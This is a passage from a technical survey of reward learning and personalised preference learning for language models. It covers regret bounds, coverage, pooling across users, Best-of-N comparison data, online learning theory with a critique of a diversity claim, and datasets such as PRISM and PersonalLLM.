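*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this effect with normally distributed response features. The learned reward has the correct weights within some familiar set of directions and possibly wrong weights outside it. For example, the true reward might equal the first of two independent standard normal features, and the learned reward their sum. If the second feature never varied in the training comparisons, the learned reward has zero excess loss. Yet choosing by it gives an expected regret of 0.45 with 10 candidates, 0.73 with 100 and 0.95 with 1,000. The paper proves that subtracting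 a penalty for unfamiliar responses can raise the true reward by order √(log N) for N candidates. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic rule for a single reward uses the same idea.

More general theorems replace 1/m with a coverage coefficient, which compares how often a policy produces given responses with how often they appear in the data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves such a bound for tasks with several steps. The regret due to a wrong reward is at most the square root of the product of coverage and excess preference loss, up to factors that depend on the number of steps and a curvature constant. This bound has the same form as the one without a margin.

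*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound that depends on coverage for every method restricted to preferences between responses from a fixed base policy, so better proofs alone can't remove this dependence for these methods. If the responses come from another language model, that model's coverage matters. When the best response is unlike the ones being compared, collecting more preferences over the same kinds of responses reduces the error only slowly.

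A related failure occurs in robotics-style control tasks. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out that researchers mostly judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. They found that such rewards could fail when used to train new agents from scratch. A likely reason is that a new agent tries things nobody gave feedback on.

### Zero pooled loss with constant regret

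Pooling breaks the chain at its first step. Suppose 70% of users prefer the first of two responses by 1 unit of reward and 30% prefer the second by 4 units. In pooled data, the first response wins with probability

0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−4) = 0.517.

A single reward that puts the first response 0.07 above the second fits this probability exactly, so its excess pooled loss is zero. But the second response's average reward is 0.5 higher. Serving the first response to everyone gives each minority user 4 units less reward than the second would, for an average regret of 1.2. Serving the second to everyone would give an average regret of 0.7, and collecting more answers doesn't change any of these numbers.

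This is consistent with the derivation above, which measures loss relative to each user's own choice probabilities. By that measure, the pooled model has an excess loss of 0.26. Its excess loss is zero only relative to the population's average probabilities, which are all we can learn from anonymous pairs. With more responses, the fitted reward follows the Borda count instead of the average reward.

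### What annotator information can repair

Shirali and colleagues ask how much a developer must know about annotators to find the single policy with the highest average reward. They focus on direct methods such as DPO.

The smallest addition they consider is a second answer from the same person, which gives an estimate of v, the variance across users of the reward difference. If d is the average difference, the pooled choice probability is approximately

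σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · v,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise that lay between the types' tastes. With the correction it favoured the responses with the highest average reward, and a correction stronger than the theory prescribes worked better still.

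The correction assumes that users don't differ too much, and it fails in the 70/30 example, where they do. If we estimate v by the paper's formula and gradually switch the correction on, the fitted difference moves from 0.07 to 0.12, further from the true value of −0.5. It can't cross zero along the way, because σ″(0) = 0 and the correction disappears there. Differences of about −2.0 and 1.9 also fit the data exactly, so the result depends on where the optimiser starts. In a dataset with many responses, other comparisons may still correct the ranking.

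At the other extreme, one person of each type answers every question. There is then a loss that uses only the questions on which everyone agrees and finds the best policy given enough data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a given user prefers the first response are e raised to that user's reward difference. Among unanimous answers, the odds in favor of the first response are the product of these individual odds, or e raised to the sum of the differences, so unanimous answers give the average difference directly.

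Keeping only unanimous answers discards a lot of data. Suppose a panel of ten people represents the 70/30 population, seven with a difference of 1 and three with a difference of −4. When all ten agree, they choose the second response 148 times as often as the first. This ratio is e⁵, which gives the correct average difference of −0.5 across the ten people. But they agree on only about one question in 10,300, so each usable record requires over 100,000 individual answers.

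Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that finds the best policy must ignore every question on which the panel disagrees. The theorem covers losses that are averages over questions and depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained policy and the reference policy.

The reason is easiest to see when the loss depends only on the reward difference that the policy implies. The expected slope of the loss must then be zero at the true average difference in every population. Two users with no preference disagree half the time, while two with differences of 3 and −3 disagree 91% of the time, although the average difference is zero in both cases. If the loss had a nonzero slope on disagreements, they would therefore shift the minimum by different amounts in populations with the same average difference. The odds between the two unanimous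 outcomes depend only on the average difference, so the slopes on those outcomes can cancel in every population.

In a test on HH-RLHF prompts, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the preferences of three simulated users who liked long, short and medium-length texts, respectively. The unanimous loss raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. However, the researchers resampled the three users' answers to each question until all three agreed. Every question therefore produced a usable label, so the comparison omits the method's main drawback, which is that it gets no usable label from a question when users disagree.

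They advise giving up direct training. A developer can instead fit a reward for each type, average the rewards, relabel the preference data with the average and then run DPO. This method also uses disagreements, but it requires training and storing several reward models. If the developer may serve different responses to different users, the average is unnecessary. In the 70/30 example, each group can get its favourite, so the regret is zero.

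### Margin and connectivity

The derivation above assumed that comparisons come from the same policy whose responses the system will later rank. Pukdee and colleagues drop this assumption and measure how well the comparisons suit a given test distribution. Their measure, the connectivity λ, considers two candidate rewards and asks how much they disagree about the compared pairs, relative to how much they disagree about the test responses:

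λ = smallest value of (mean squared disagreement about differences in compared pairs) / (variance of the disagreement over test responses).

If λ is small, two rewards can agree on nearly all training comparisons and still differ a lot at test time. κ·λ/2 replaces c in the chain for pairs. For a fixed list of responses, λ is a known measure of how well connected the comparison graph is, and for linear rewards it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

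Suppose the test responses are A, B and C in equal shares. If Ana compares all three pairs equally often, λ is 3. If she compares only A with B and B with C, equally often, λ is 1.5. If 99% of her comparisons are between A and B and 1% are between B and C, λ falls to 0.045. The same excess loss then allows 67 times as much squared error as when she compares all three pairs equally often.

Their accuracy bound depends on connectivity and the margin, which is the true reward difference within a test pair. For every threshold t, the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly is at least the share with a margin of t or more, minus a term proportional to the estimation error divided by t²·λ. The argument is the same as for the regret bound with a margin. Their bound on the squared error typically shrinks as 1/√n, more slowly than the d/n rate for a single linear reward.

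Even high accuracy on random pairs does not guarantee low regret. Suppose a model ranks 40 responses perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It gets only 39 of the 780 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 95%, but it always selects the worst response. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes the general problem as a proxy gap between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces.

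In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. They also trained four linear rewards on frozen Llama 3.1 8B features, each with 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them on UltraFeedback using labels from another reward model.

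| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, a dataset of ranked Reddit answers, did better than the two datasets with larger margins and lower connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, but it was also the only one tested on its own kind of data. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy. We can't tell much from four datasets about how well connectivity predicts accuracy in general.

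### Best-of-N preference data

Developers often create comparisons by sampling N responses to a prompt, having a judge pick the best and pairing it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which reward such data teach. They assume a judge who never errs. In the simplest version, the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same policy. If F(a) is the share of sampled responses that are no better than a, and no single response is common, the learned reward is approximately

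(N − 1) · log F(a) + constant.

The learned reward ranks responses correctly, and the differences between responses grow with N. The learned difference between a response at the 90th percentile and the median response is 0.6 at N = 2 and 8.8 at N = 16.

However, the formula doesn't include how strong the user's preferences are. Two users who rank every response the same way give the same data, even if one slightly prefers one response to another and the other user strongly dislikes the lower-ranked one. Best-of-N data from a judge who never errs can therefore identify each user's best response, but not the average reward in a population like the 70/30 example.

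The formula also spaces responses unevenly. At N = 16, the learned rewards at the 1st and 10th percentiles differ by 35, while those at the 90th and 99th differ by only 1.4. Regret depends on the top of the ranking, where these data separate responses least. If the rejected response is instead the worst of N fresh samples, the difference between the 90th and 99th percentiles rises to 36.

In practice, the rejected response comes from the same N samples as the chosen one. The better response then wins every comparison, so an unrestricted fit drives the reward differences to infinity. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with bounded rewards, the result approaches that of the simpler versions as N grows.

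Larger margins come with lower connectivity. As N grows, nearly every comparison involves the very best responses, and comparisons among mediocre ones disappear. In the worst case, connectivity shrinks exponentially in N. The accuracy bound has N²·λ in the denominator of the error term, which suggests that an intermediate N is best. But the theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the size of the learned rewards, which grow in proportion to N. Raising the limit shrinks the curvature of the loss exponentially, so a large N also weakens the bound through its constant, an effect that the N²·λ factor does not include.

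In simulations, larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few comparisons. From about 8,000 comparisons onwards, N = 2 was at least as accurate, and at 131,072 its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, with a reward model as the judge, N = 2 matched larger N as comparisons increased but didn't exceed it. There, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses.

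Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce, but this advice depends on how much work each label takes. They state that a knockout tournament finds the best of N responses in about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. The tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. If annotators compare two responses at a time, the 2,048 labels with N = 16 take 30,720 judgements, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 labels with N = 2. The advice holds when people can pick the best of many options at a glance, as they might with images.

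The choice of responses to sample also matters, because the learned difference between two responses grows with the share of samples that fall between them in quality. Sampling many mediocre answers should therefore help separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. In an experiment with N = 4 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, oversampling low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while oversampling high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. Oversampling the highest-scoring answers also reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems, where each test pair contained a correct solution and a plausible wrong one.

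## Online learning and the claim that user diversity bounds regret

Most of the guarantees so far concern a fixed dataset. In online learning, the learner chooses which responses to show, collects the answers and updates its estimates, so early mistakes affect the data it gets later. Suppose a learner always shows Ana the two responses with the highest estimated rewards. If it first compares A with C and Ana picks C, which has a 12% chance, A drops to last place. From then on Ana sees only B and C, so the learner never corrects its estimate of A, her favourite, and she loses at least 1 unit of reward on every question.

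Online theory usually studies total regret over T rounds, which in this example grows in proportion to T. Growth of order log T is much slower, and bounded total regret means that the learner eventually stops making mistakes. Kang claims that personalised learning achieves bounded regret if and only if users are diverse enough.

### Greedy learning with known users

Kang's model has shared features and a weight vector for each of finitely many users. Each round has four steps:

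1. A user and a prompt arrive at random, and the learner knows who the user is.
2. The learner samples K responses from its current policy for that user, and the user picks one.
3. The learner refits the features and everyone's weights to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
4. It gives each response a new probability proportional to π₀(a)·e^(η·r̂(a)), where π₀ is the reference policy, r̂ is the learned reward for that user and η is a fixed positive number.

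The method is greedy because it follows the current estimates and never explores on purpose, but step 4 still produces some exploration. If all centred rewards lie within ±B, every response keeps at least e^(−2ηB) of its reference probability, so the trap in the first example can't be complete. With η = 1, a learner that knows Ana's reward exactly still samples C 9% of the time.

Kang counts only the regret of the response that the learned reward ranks first, and calls this temperature-zero regret. This measure excludes the regret of the sampled responses that users see during learning.

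### The conditions and the theorems

The theorems assume two conditions. C1 requires the candidate models, which include the true one, to form a compact set on which rewards vary continuously. C2 requires a uniform margin, meaning that the best response's reward exceeds every other response's by at least Δmin under every candidate model and for almost every user and prompt.

Together, these conditions imply that a model's average regret is either zero or at least some positive number ε₀. Two models whose rewards differ by less than Δmin/2 everywhere must rank the same responses first. A compact set can't contain infinitely many models that are all at least that far apart, so there are only finitely many ways to pick the top responses.

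To define diversity, Kang compares the true model with rival models that have nearly the same user weights but different features. If g is the difference between the two models' features for a response, and w_i are the true weights of user i, the diversity quantity is

D = average over users, prompts and responses of (w_i · g)².

The population satisfies the condition if D exceeds some fixed positive number for every rival whose regret is at least ε₀, however close the rival's weights are to the true ones. Kang proves that this holds whenever the users' weights span every feature direction.

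Under C1, C2 and diversity, the greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit for all T. The proof shows that any model with positive regret has an excess preference loss of at least some γ₀ > 0. The probability that the learner still selects such a model after t rounds falls exponentially in t, and these probabilities add up to a finite number. If diversity fails, a second theorem says that the worst-case regret of every learner whose sampling stays close enough to the reference policy is at least

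Δmin·ε₀/(8Δmax) · log T

for large T, where Δmax is the largest possible regret in one round. Kang concludes that diversity is both necessary and sufficient.

A further theorem covers offline data sampled from the reference policy. Under C1 and C2 alone, expected regret falls exponentially with the number of answers n, so reaching a regret of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) answers. A lower bound shows that no method can do better than exponential decay if at least two candidate models disagree about the top responses.

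### Diversity can't fail under these conditions

Lemma F.1, in the offline proof, undermines the claim that diversity is necessary. It derives the positive loss gap γ₀ from C1 and C2 alone, and Theorem E.14, which supports the online results, states that this gap is equivalent to diversity. Every class that satisfies C1 and C2 therefore also satisfies the diversity condition. The logarithmic lower bound assumes C1, C2 and a failure of diversity, so it applies to no class. Kang doesn't draw this conclusion and remarks only that the offline theorem needs no extra assumption.

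Replacing the true features with the rival's changes user i's reward for a response by w_i · g. D is therefore the mean squared reward change over users. If D is zero, no user's reward changes for any response that the reference policy can produce, so all choices and all best responses stay the same.

The full condition concerns sequences of models, but the argument is similar. If the rival's weights differ from the true ones by at most r, and M is the greatest possible length of a feature vector, the mean squared difference between the two models' rewards is at most

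2D + 2M²r².

If diversity failed, there would be a sequence of true models and rivals for which D and r both shrink to zero while the regret stays at or above ε₀. Because the class is compact, both models converge along some subsequence. Their limits have the same rewards, so the largest reward difference between the two models, ignoring prompts that have probability zero, shrinks to zero along that subsequence. Regret is at most twice this difference, so it also shrinks to zero, which contradicts its staying at or above ε₀.

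The training users from the earlier example, who cared about brevity but not warmth, illustrate this. Their weights don't span both feature directions, but failing to learn warmth causes them no regret, because warmth doesn't affect which response any of them likes best. If a feature does affect a user's choice of response, it can be detected in that user's answers.

An earlier theorem leads to the same conclusion. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves bounded regret for a single shared reward under the same two conditions, without mentioning diversity. The personalised problem becomes a case of this one if we treat the user's identifier as part of the prompt, so the theorem gives bounded regret even if all users are identical.

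### What diversity may still affect

Diversity may affect how long the learner keeps making mistakes. For rivals with nearly the true weights, Kang's proof gives a loss gap at least proportional to D. A small D therefore allows a small gap, and as the gap shrinks, the regret bound grows at least as fast as the gap's inverse square. If only one user in a thousand cares about warmth, few answers reveal an error in that feature. But the paper doesn't show that learning is faster overall with a more varied population, and more variation also gives the learner more to find out.

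Diversity also matters for people who join after training, but the theorem doesn't cover them because it assumes a fixed set of users who keep returning.

Whether regret is bounded or logarithmic depends more on the margin than on user diversity. Suppose that, for every small t, a share t of prompts has a margin below t. After n rounds, reward errors are of order 1/√n, so the learner picks the wrong response for a share of prompts of order 1/√n, and each mistake adds about 1/√n to the regret. The expected regret in that round is therefore about 1/n, which sums to about log T over T rounds, whether or not the users are diverse.

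### A margin for every candidate

C2 is a strong assumption because it applies to every candidate model as well as the true one. Suppose the learner allows the reward difference between responses A and B to be anything from −1 to 1. This range includes 0, where the two responses tie, so C2 fails. To get a margin of 0.5, the learner would have to exclude all differences between −0.5 and 0.5 before seeing any data.

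This problem affects any class of models without gaps. C2 requires models with nearly equal rewards to pick the same top responses, so moving gradually through such a class can never change a top response. If the weights can take any value within some limits, as in ordinary training, C2 holds only if all candidates already agree on every best response, which leaves nothing to learn.

Kang defends the condition by arguing that people can't reliably perceive very small differences in quality. That is a reason to ignore near-ties when measuring regret, but the models the learner fits still include them.

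With finitely many recurring prompts, a weaker form of the result can still hold, in which only the true reward needs a margin Δ. A candidate reward can then rank the wrong response first only if it differs from the true reward by at least Δ/2 somewhere. By compactness, the excess losses of all candidates with an error this large are above a common positive minimum, so the learner still rejects them with exponentially growing certainty.

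### How large the bound is

The bound on total regret is

Δmax · ( 1 + ⌈log(2N)/c⌉ + 1/(e^c − 1) ), with c = γ²/(128·(log K + 2B)²) and γ = e^(−2ηBK)·γ₀,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and N is the number of models needed to approximate every candidate to within γ/32. The factor e^(−2ηBK) comes from the worst case for exploration. A response may keep only e^(−2ηB) of its reference probability, so a slate of K responses may keep only the Kth power of that. The proof has to allow for the possibility that the informative slates are the ones that the learner now avoids.

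Let K = 2, B = 1, η = 1, Δmax = 2 and γ₀ = 0.033, the excess loss at which Ana's top response can first change. The exponential factor is 0.018 and c is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even with N = 1, the bound exceeds 8 billion units of reward. A learner that chose the worst response every time would need over 4 billion rounds to lose that much. Doubling η makes the bound about 3,000 times larger, because c contains the square of the exponential factor. Using slates of three instead of pairs makes it about 72 times larger, even though a choice from three gives more information.

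The offline bound doesn't contain the exponential factor, because its data come from the reference policy. But with the same γ₀, lowering that bound tenfold takes about two million more answers. For comparison, suppose someone repeatedly compares two responses that differ by 1 unit and we pick the one that wins more often. The corresponding bound on the probability of a wrong pick falls tenfold with every 19 answers. The theorem correctly identifies exponential decay, but a developer can't use its constants to decide how much data to collect.

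### The simulation

Kang tested the online method on ten simulated users with ten shared features. Each user had 100 prompts with 100 possible responses, and the smallest margin was 1.0. The simulation ran for 400,000 rounds, once for each value of η:

| η | Total regret after 200,000 rounds | Total regret after 400,000 rounds | Round of the last mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
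| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

The learner made mistakes in fewer than 2% of rounds, and nearly all of these mistakes came early. Each added about 6 units of regret, so centred rewards must reach at least about 3 in absolute value. With B = 3 and η = 1, the theorem's bound would exceed 10¹⁵, even with the largest loss gap that the formula allows.

The runs don't show whether regret is bounded or grows logarithmically. With a smallest margin of 1.0, the logarithmic lower bound would be less than 2 units by round 400,000, which is too small to detect next to 40,000. With only one run for each value of η, we also can't tell whether the differences in total regret come from η or from chance.

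The simulation differs from the theorem's method in several ways. In each comparison, it drew one response from the learner's policy and the other from the uniform reference policy, which guarantees more exploration than drawing both from the learned policy, as the theorem's method does. The learner also used an approximate fitting procedure with a small penalty on large parameters, and it didn't refit after every round.

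The simulation's main limitation is that it had no low-diversity group, so it couldn't test whether diversity matters. Kang's diversity diagnostic was 17.5 for the only population used. The diagnostic is the variance across users of the reward difference between the top two responses in the hardest cases. If all users had the same weights, it would be zero, but the theorem's condition would still hold.

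The online test has as many features as users, so the shared model can also reproduce any ten rewards of the simulated form, and the test amounts to ten separate learning problems. An offline test with 10, 50 and 100 users did involve sharing for the two larger groups, and regret fell roughly exponentially in all three. This test doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either, because the number of users changed along with their diversity.

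### Three ways to count regret

Kang's single-reward paper asks why greedy methods seem to work better than earlier theory predicts. Wu and colleagues had proved in 2025 that the total KL-regularised regret of greedy learning grows at most as log T. The KL-regularised value of a policy is

average reward − (1/η) · KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best policy by this measure gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a)·e^(η·r(a)), with r the true reward. KL-regularised regret is how far the learned policy's value falls short of this optimum, and it equals the divergence between the two policies divided by η.

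Here are three learned rewards for Ana, whose true centred rewards are 1, 0 and −1, with η = 1 and a uniform reference policy:

| Learned rewards for A, B and C | Regret of the top-ranked response | KL-regularised regret | Average loss from a sampled response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.8, 0, −0.8 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.52 |
| 0.4, 0.6, −1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

In the second row, the learner already knows the best response but not its exact reward. KL-regularised regret is roughly proportional to the squared reward error, which shrinks as 1/n. The per-round regret after n rounds is therefore also of order 1/n, and the total over T rounds grows as log T. By contrast, choosing the top-ranked response gives zero regret once the reward errors are small enough compared with the margin.

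These results describe different quantities, so the bounded total doesn't improve on the logarithmic one. A system that samples from the learned policy also incurs the loss shown in the last column. Even when its estimate of Ana's reward is exact, its responses are on average 0.42 units worse than A. Neither theorem's bound includes this loss, whose total grows in proportion to T while the system keeps sampling this way.

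Kang tested the single-reward theory with six possible responses and 50 runs of 200 rounds for each of three values of η. The regret of the top-ranked response fell to nearly zero before round 100. Kang acknowledges that C2 fails for the fitted class, because the class includes a reward of zero for everything. The true reward did have a margin of at least 0.27, because Kang tried candidate problems until one, the 47th, had a large enough margin.

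In an offline test with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the average regret better than a curve proportional to 1/n, with an R² of 0.875 against 0.656 on a logarithmic scale. But this comparison favours the exponential curve, because it had two adjustable parameters and the 1/n curve had one.

### Latent states and imperfect sources

A learner may also know the possible types of user in advance. *Latent Preference Bandits* (Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson, 2025) studies a user who belongs to one of m latent states. Each state has a known ordering of k actions, such as films to recommend. In each round the learner picks one action and receives a numerical rating. Two users in the same state rank the actions identically but may use different rating scales.

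A simple method considers only actions that are best in at least one state. There are at most m of these, so a standard bandit algorithm has total regret of order √(min(k, m)·T). With 300 films and five states, this is about an eighth of the usual √(kT).

Mwai and colleagues also adapt an older lower bound, which says that for fixed rewards the regret of any consistently good method must eventually grow at least as fast as a constant times log T. This holds even if the learner knows the ordering, because it can't tell from ratings of the apparently best action whether another action is better. It has to keep checking, and every check adds regret. If the learner knew the exact average ratings in each state, and these differed between states, total regret could stay bounded. Kang gets bounded regret without this knowledge because checking adds no regret in that setting.

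Their own algorithm, lpbTS, estimates how well each state's ordering fits the ratings so far, samples a state based on that fit and picks the state's best action. They prove no regret bound for it. On simulated users and on tasks built from film ratings, lpbTS did about as well as a method given each state's exact average ratings when users shared a rating scale, and better when they didn't. It needs a fixed list of actions, so it is better suited to choosing between response styles than between newly written responses.

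Feedback can also come from several imperfect sources. Shi, Liang and colleagues (*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, 2026) assume that there is one ideal reward and that M sources label every comparison. Each source's choice probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over T rounds. Their method's regret is of order √(T/M) + ω, up to logarithmic factors, and a lower bound shows that no method can achieve a better order. Pooling all labels as if they were correct can lead to regret of order ω√T. With T = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 20, the two expressions equal 70 and 2,000, ignoring constants.

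The bound is useful if the deviations are rare or fade over time. Lasting differences in taste add to ω at a constant rate. If Ana's reward is the ideal and Ben labels comparisons of A with B, his choice probability is off by 61 percentage points every time. Over 10,000 rounds, ω is about 6,100, and the regret bound grows in proportion to T. This kind of theory models Ben's taste as an error to work around rather than a preference to satisfy.

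| Result | What the regret measures | Order of total regret | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang, personalised | Top-ranked response for each user | Bounded | Finitely many known users, compact class, margin for every candidate, exact fitting |
| Kang, single reward | Top-ranked response | Bounded | One shared reward, otherwise the same |
| Wu and colleagues | Distance from the best KL-regularised policy | log T | One shared reward, class of limited size |
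| Mwai and colleagues | Action chosen in each round | √(min(k, m)·T) in the worst case, at least log T for fixed rewards | Known orderings, numerical ratings |
| Shi and colleagues | Policy used, judged by one ideal reward | √(T/M) + ω | M labels per comparison, limited total deviation of each source |

### Users who arrive only once

Bounded regret is impossible if new users keep arriving and the learner has to find out what each of them wants. Suppose every new user is equally likely to have Ana's reward or Ben's. The best first response is B, which has an average regret of 0.5, so the learner incurs at least this much regret on average for each new user, however many people it has already served. If sessions have a fixed length, total regret grows in proportion to T.

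Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, study this setting with an AI tutor. Each student arrives once and asks 24 questions. For every question, the system chooses two of six personas (system prompts for different teaching styles), and the student picks the better answer.

Puech and colleagues count the regret of both displayed answers. Because the two personas must differ, even a system that knew the student perfectly would incur regret on every question equal to the difference between the best and second-best answers. They subtract this unavoidable regret and report the rest as excess regret.

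Puech and colleagues' method, CODuel, models the weights of earlier students as a mixture of normal distributions. It uses this mixture as the starting estimate for each new student and updates the estimate after every answer. It uses what it learned from earlier students only while doing so predicts choices better than learning about each student from scratch. They prove no regret bound for the method.

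The researchers tested the method on three groups of 350 arrivals, with students and topics they hadn't used to develop it. The students in the first group followed eight new written profiles. Those in the other two combined many separate traits, with some quirks added in the third group. A language model simulated the students. On 204 comparisons, it agreed with one researcher about 74% of the time and with another about 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. The table gives the percentage of excess regret that each method removed, relative to showing random pairs of personas.

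| Method | New profiles | Combined traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair of personas for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| Learning about each student from scratch | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best earlier method for that group | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best linear reward for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Compared with learning about each student from scratch, using information from earlier students reduced CODuel's excess regret per student by 14% to 16% in the first quarter of arrivals and by 27% to 31% in the last quarter. The excess regret still didn't approach zero, as we would expect when every student has to reveal their own taste.

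In a separate simulation, CODuel gained most when users belonged to a few distinct types and least when their weights varied continuously. When users had no structure in common, relying on earlier users without a check raised the excess regret by 13% compared with learning about each user from scratch. With the check, CODuel did about as well as learning from scratch.

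## Tests on language-model preference data

The theorems for labelled data assume that a few shared features account for everyone's tastes and that each user answers enough questions to estimate their weights on those features. Most tests of these assumptions on language models use three datasets, one of which has simulated users.

### Three datasets

In PRISM, participants began each conversation with their own prompt and rated responses from up to four language models on a sliding scale. They then continued with the highest-rated model, rating two more responses at every turn. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) count 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about five conversations per participant. The models were instructed to keep responses under 50 words, so the data contain little information about who prefers long answers.

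The TL;DR summarisation data come from Reddit. Each record contains a post, two summaries, a worker's identifier and that worker's choice. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, find 40 workers who appear in both the training and test sets. These workers gave about 150,000 answers, an average of about 3,750 each.

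PersonalLLM, the benchmark with ten reward models, contains 10,402 prompts. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) simulates users by drawing ten random weights that add up to 1 and using them to average the ten models' scores. A parameter α controls how unequal the weights are. At α = 0.001, nearly every user's scores match one reward model's, so the population consists of about ten types. Even at α = 0.1, a setting labelled "near uniform", a user's largest weight averages at least 0.55, whereas ten equal weights would be 0.1 each. For each prompt, the simulated user prefers the response with the highest score to the one with the lowest, without noise.

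Ten shared features therefore reproduce every PersonalLLM user exactly, so results on this dataset can't show whether people's tastes have this structure.

### Answers per user and the bounds

For the two human datasets and PersonalLLM, the table gives √(8/n), the order of the error with eight known features and n answers per user. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also uses PRISM, but derives more comparisons from each person's ratings than Bose and colleagues do.

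| Data | Training users | Answers per user | √(8/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 643 people | 4 | 1.4 |
| PRISM, Rezk and colleagues | 1,232 people | 22 | 0.60 |
| PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues | 1,000 simulated | 45 | 0.42 |
| TL;DR, Bose and colleagues | 20 people | 150 | 0.23 |
| TL;DR, all answers | 40 people | 3,750 | 0.05 |

This figure falls to 0.1 at 800 answers per user. Only the full TL;DR data exceed that number, and 40 workers are too few to represent the tastes of a large population.

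The datasets fall even further short of what the bounds for learning the features require. In the first row, all users together supply about 2,500 comparisons. A model with two shared features on 4,096-dimensional embeddings has 9,478 parameters, nearly four times as many, so the bound based on the parameter count guarantees nothing. Methods can still beat chance because their embeddings come from models that already capture a good deal of what people like in general.

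### Prompts that reveal their author

PRISM participants also write their own prompts, so two people hardly ever judge the same pair of responses, and collecting more answers per person wouldn't solve this. Suppose Ana asks only about mortgages and prefers short answers, while Ben asks only about pensions and prefers worked examples. A single reward that favours short answers about mortgages and worked examples about pensions fits both of them perfectly, so we can't tell from their choices whether their preferences differ.

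If no prompt comes from more than one user, a single reward that can vary freely with the prompt can score each response as the prompt's author would. It gives the same choice probabilities as separate user rewards, so we can't tell the two apart from the data. Differences between users become identifiable only if we restrict how a reward can vary with the prompt, for example by making it linear in known features. Kirk and colleagues make the related point that a model trained on pooled answers can learn some individual preferences from the prompts alone, because different people ask different things.

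A newer dataset, Community Alignment, avoids this problem for some of its prompts. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. The researchers also generated candidate responses to differ from each other, since comparing near-identical responses reveals little about annotators' preferences.

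### How often people agree with themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people's preferences stay the same over time. Participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

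If every comparison had the same reward difference, people who agree with themselves 68% of the time would choose the better response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.4. Even if the differences vary, no reward model could predict more than 80% of these people's individual choices.

The estimate is rough because it comes from only 75 comparisons by ten people, which makes the standard error at least 5 percentage points. Remembering the first answer would raise the agreement, while repeat answers of "about the same" would lower it. We can't calculate persistent disagreement from these data, because each participant judged responses to their own questions. Community Alignment has several people per prompt, but combining the two datasets doesn't help, because its annotators are different people answering different questions.

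### LoRe

LoRe applies the shared-features model to embeddings from a frozen, pretrained reward model. A trainable matrix maps each 4,096-entry embedding to B features. Each user's weights on these features must be nonnegative and add up to 1. Training fits the matrix and all the weights together by maximum likelihood, averaging the loss within each user first so that users with many answers don't count more than others. For a new user, LoRe fits only that user's weights. Bose and colleagues choose B between 2 and 50 by cross-validation.

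The constraint on the weights makes every user's reward an average of the B learned rewards. If some users have Ana's reward and others the exact opposite, LoRe needs two learned rewards, while a model with unconstrained weights would need only one. LoRe also can't represent a new user whose reward isn't one of these averages. But the constraint limits how far a few unrepresentative answers can shift a new user's estimated reward.

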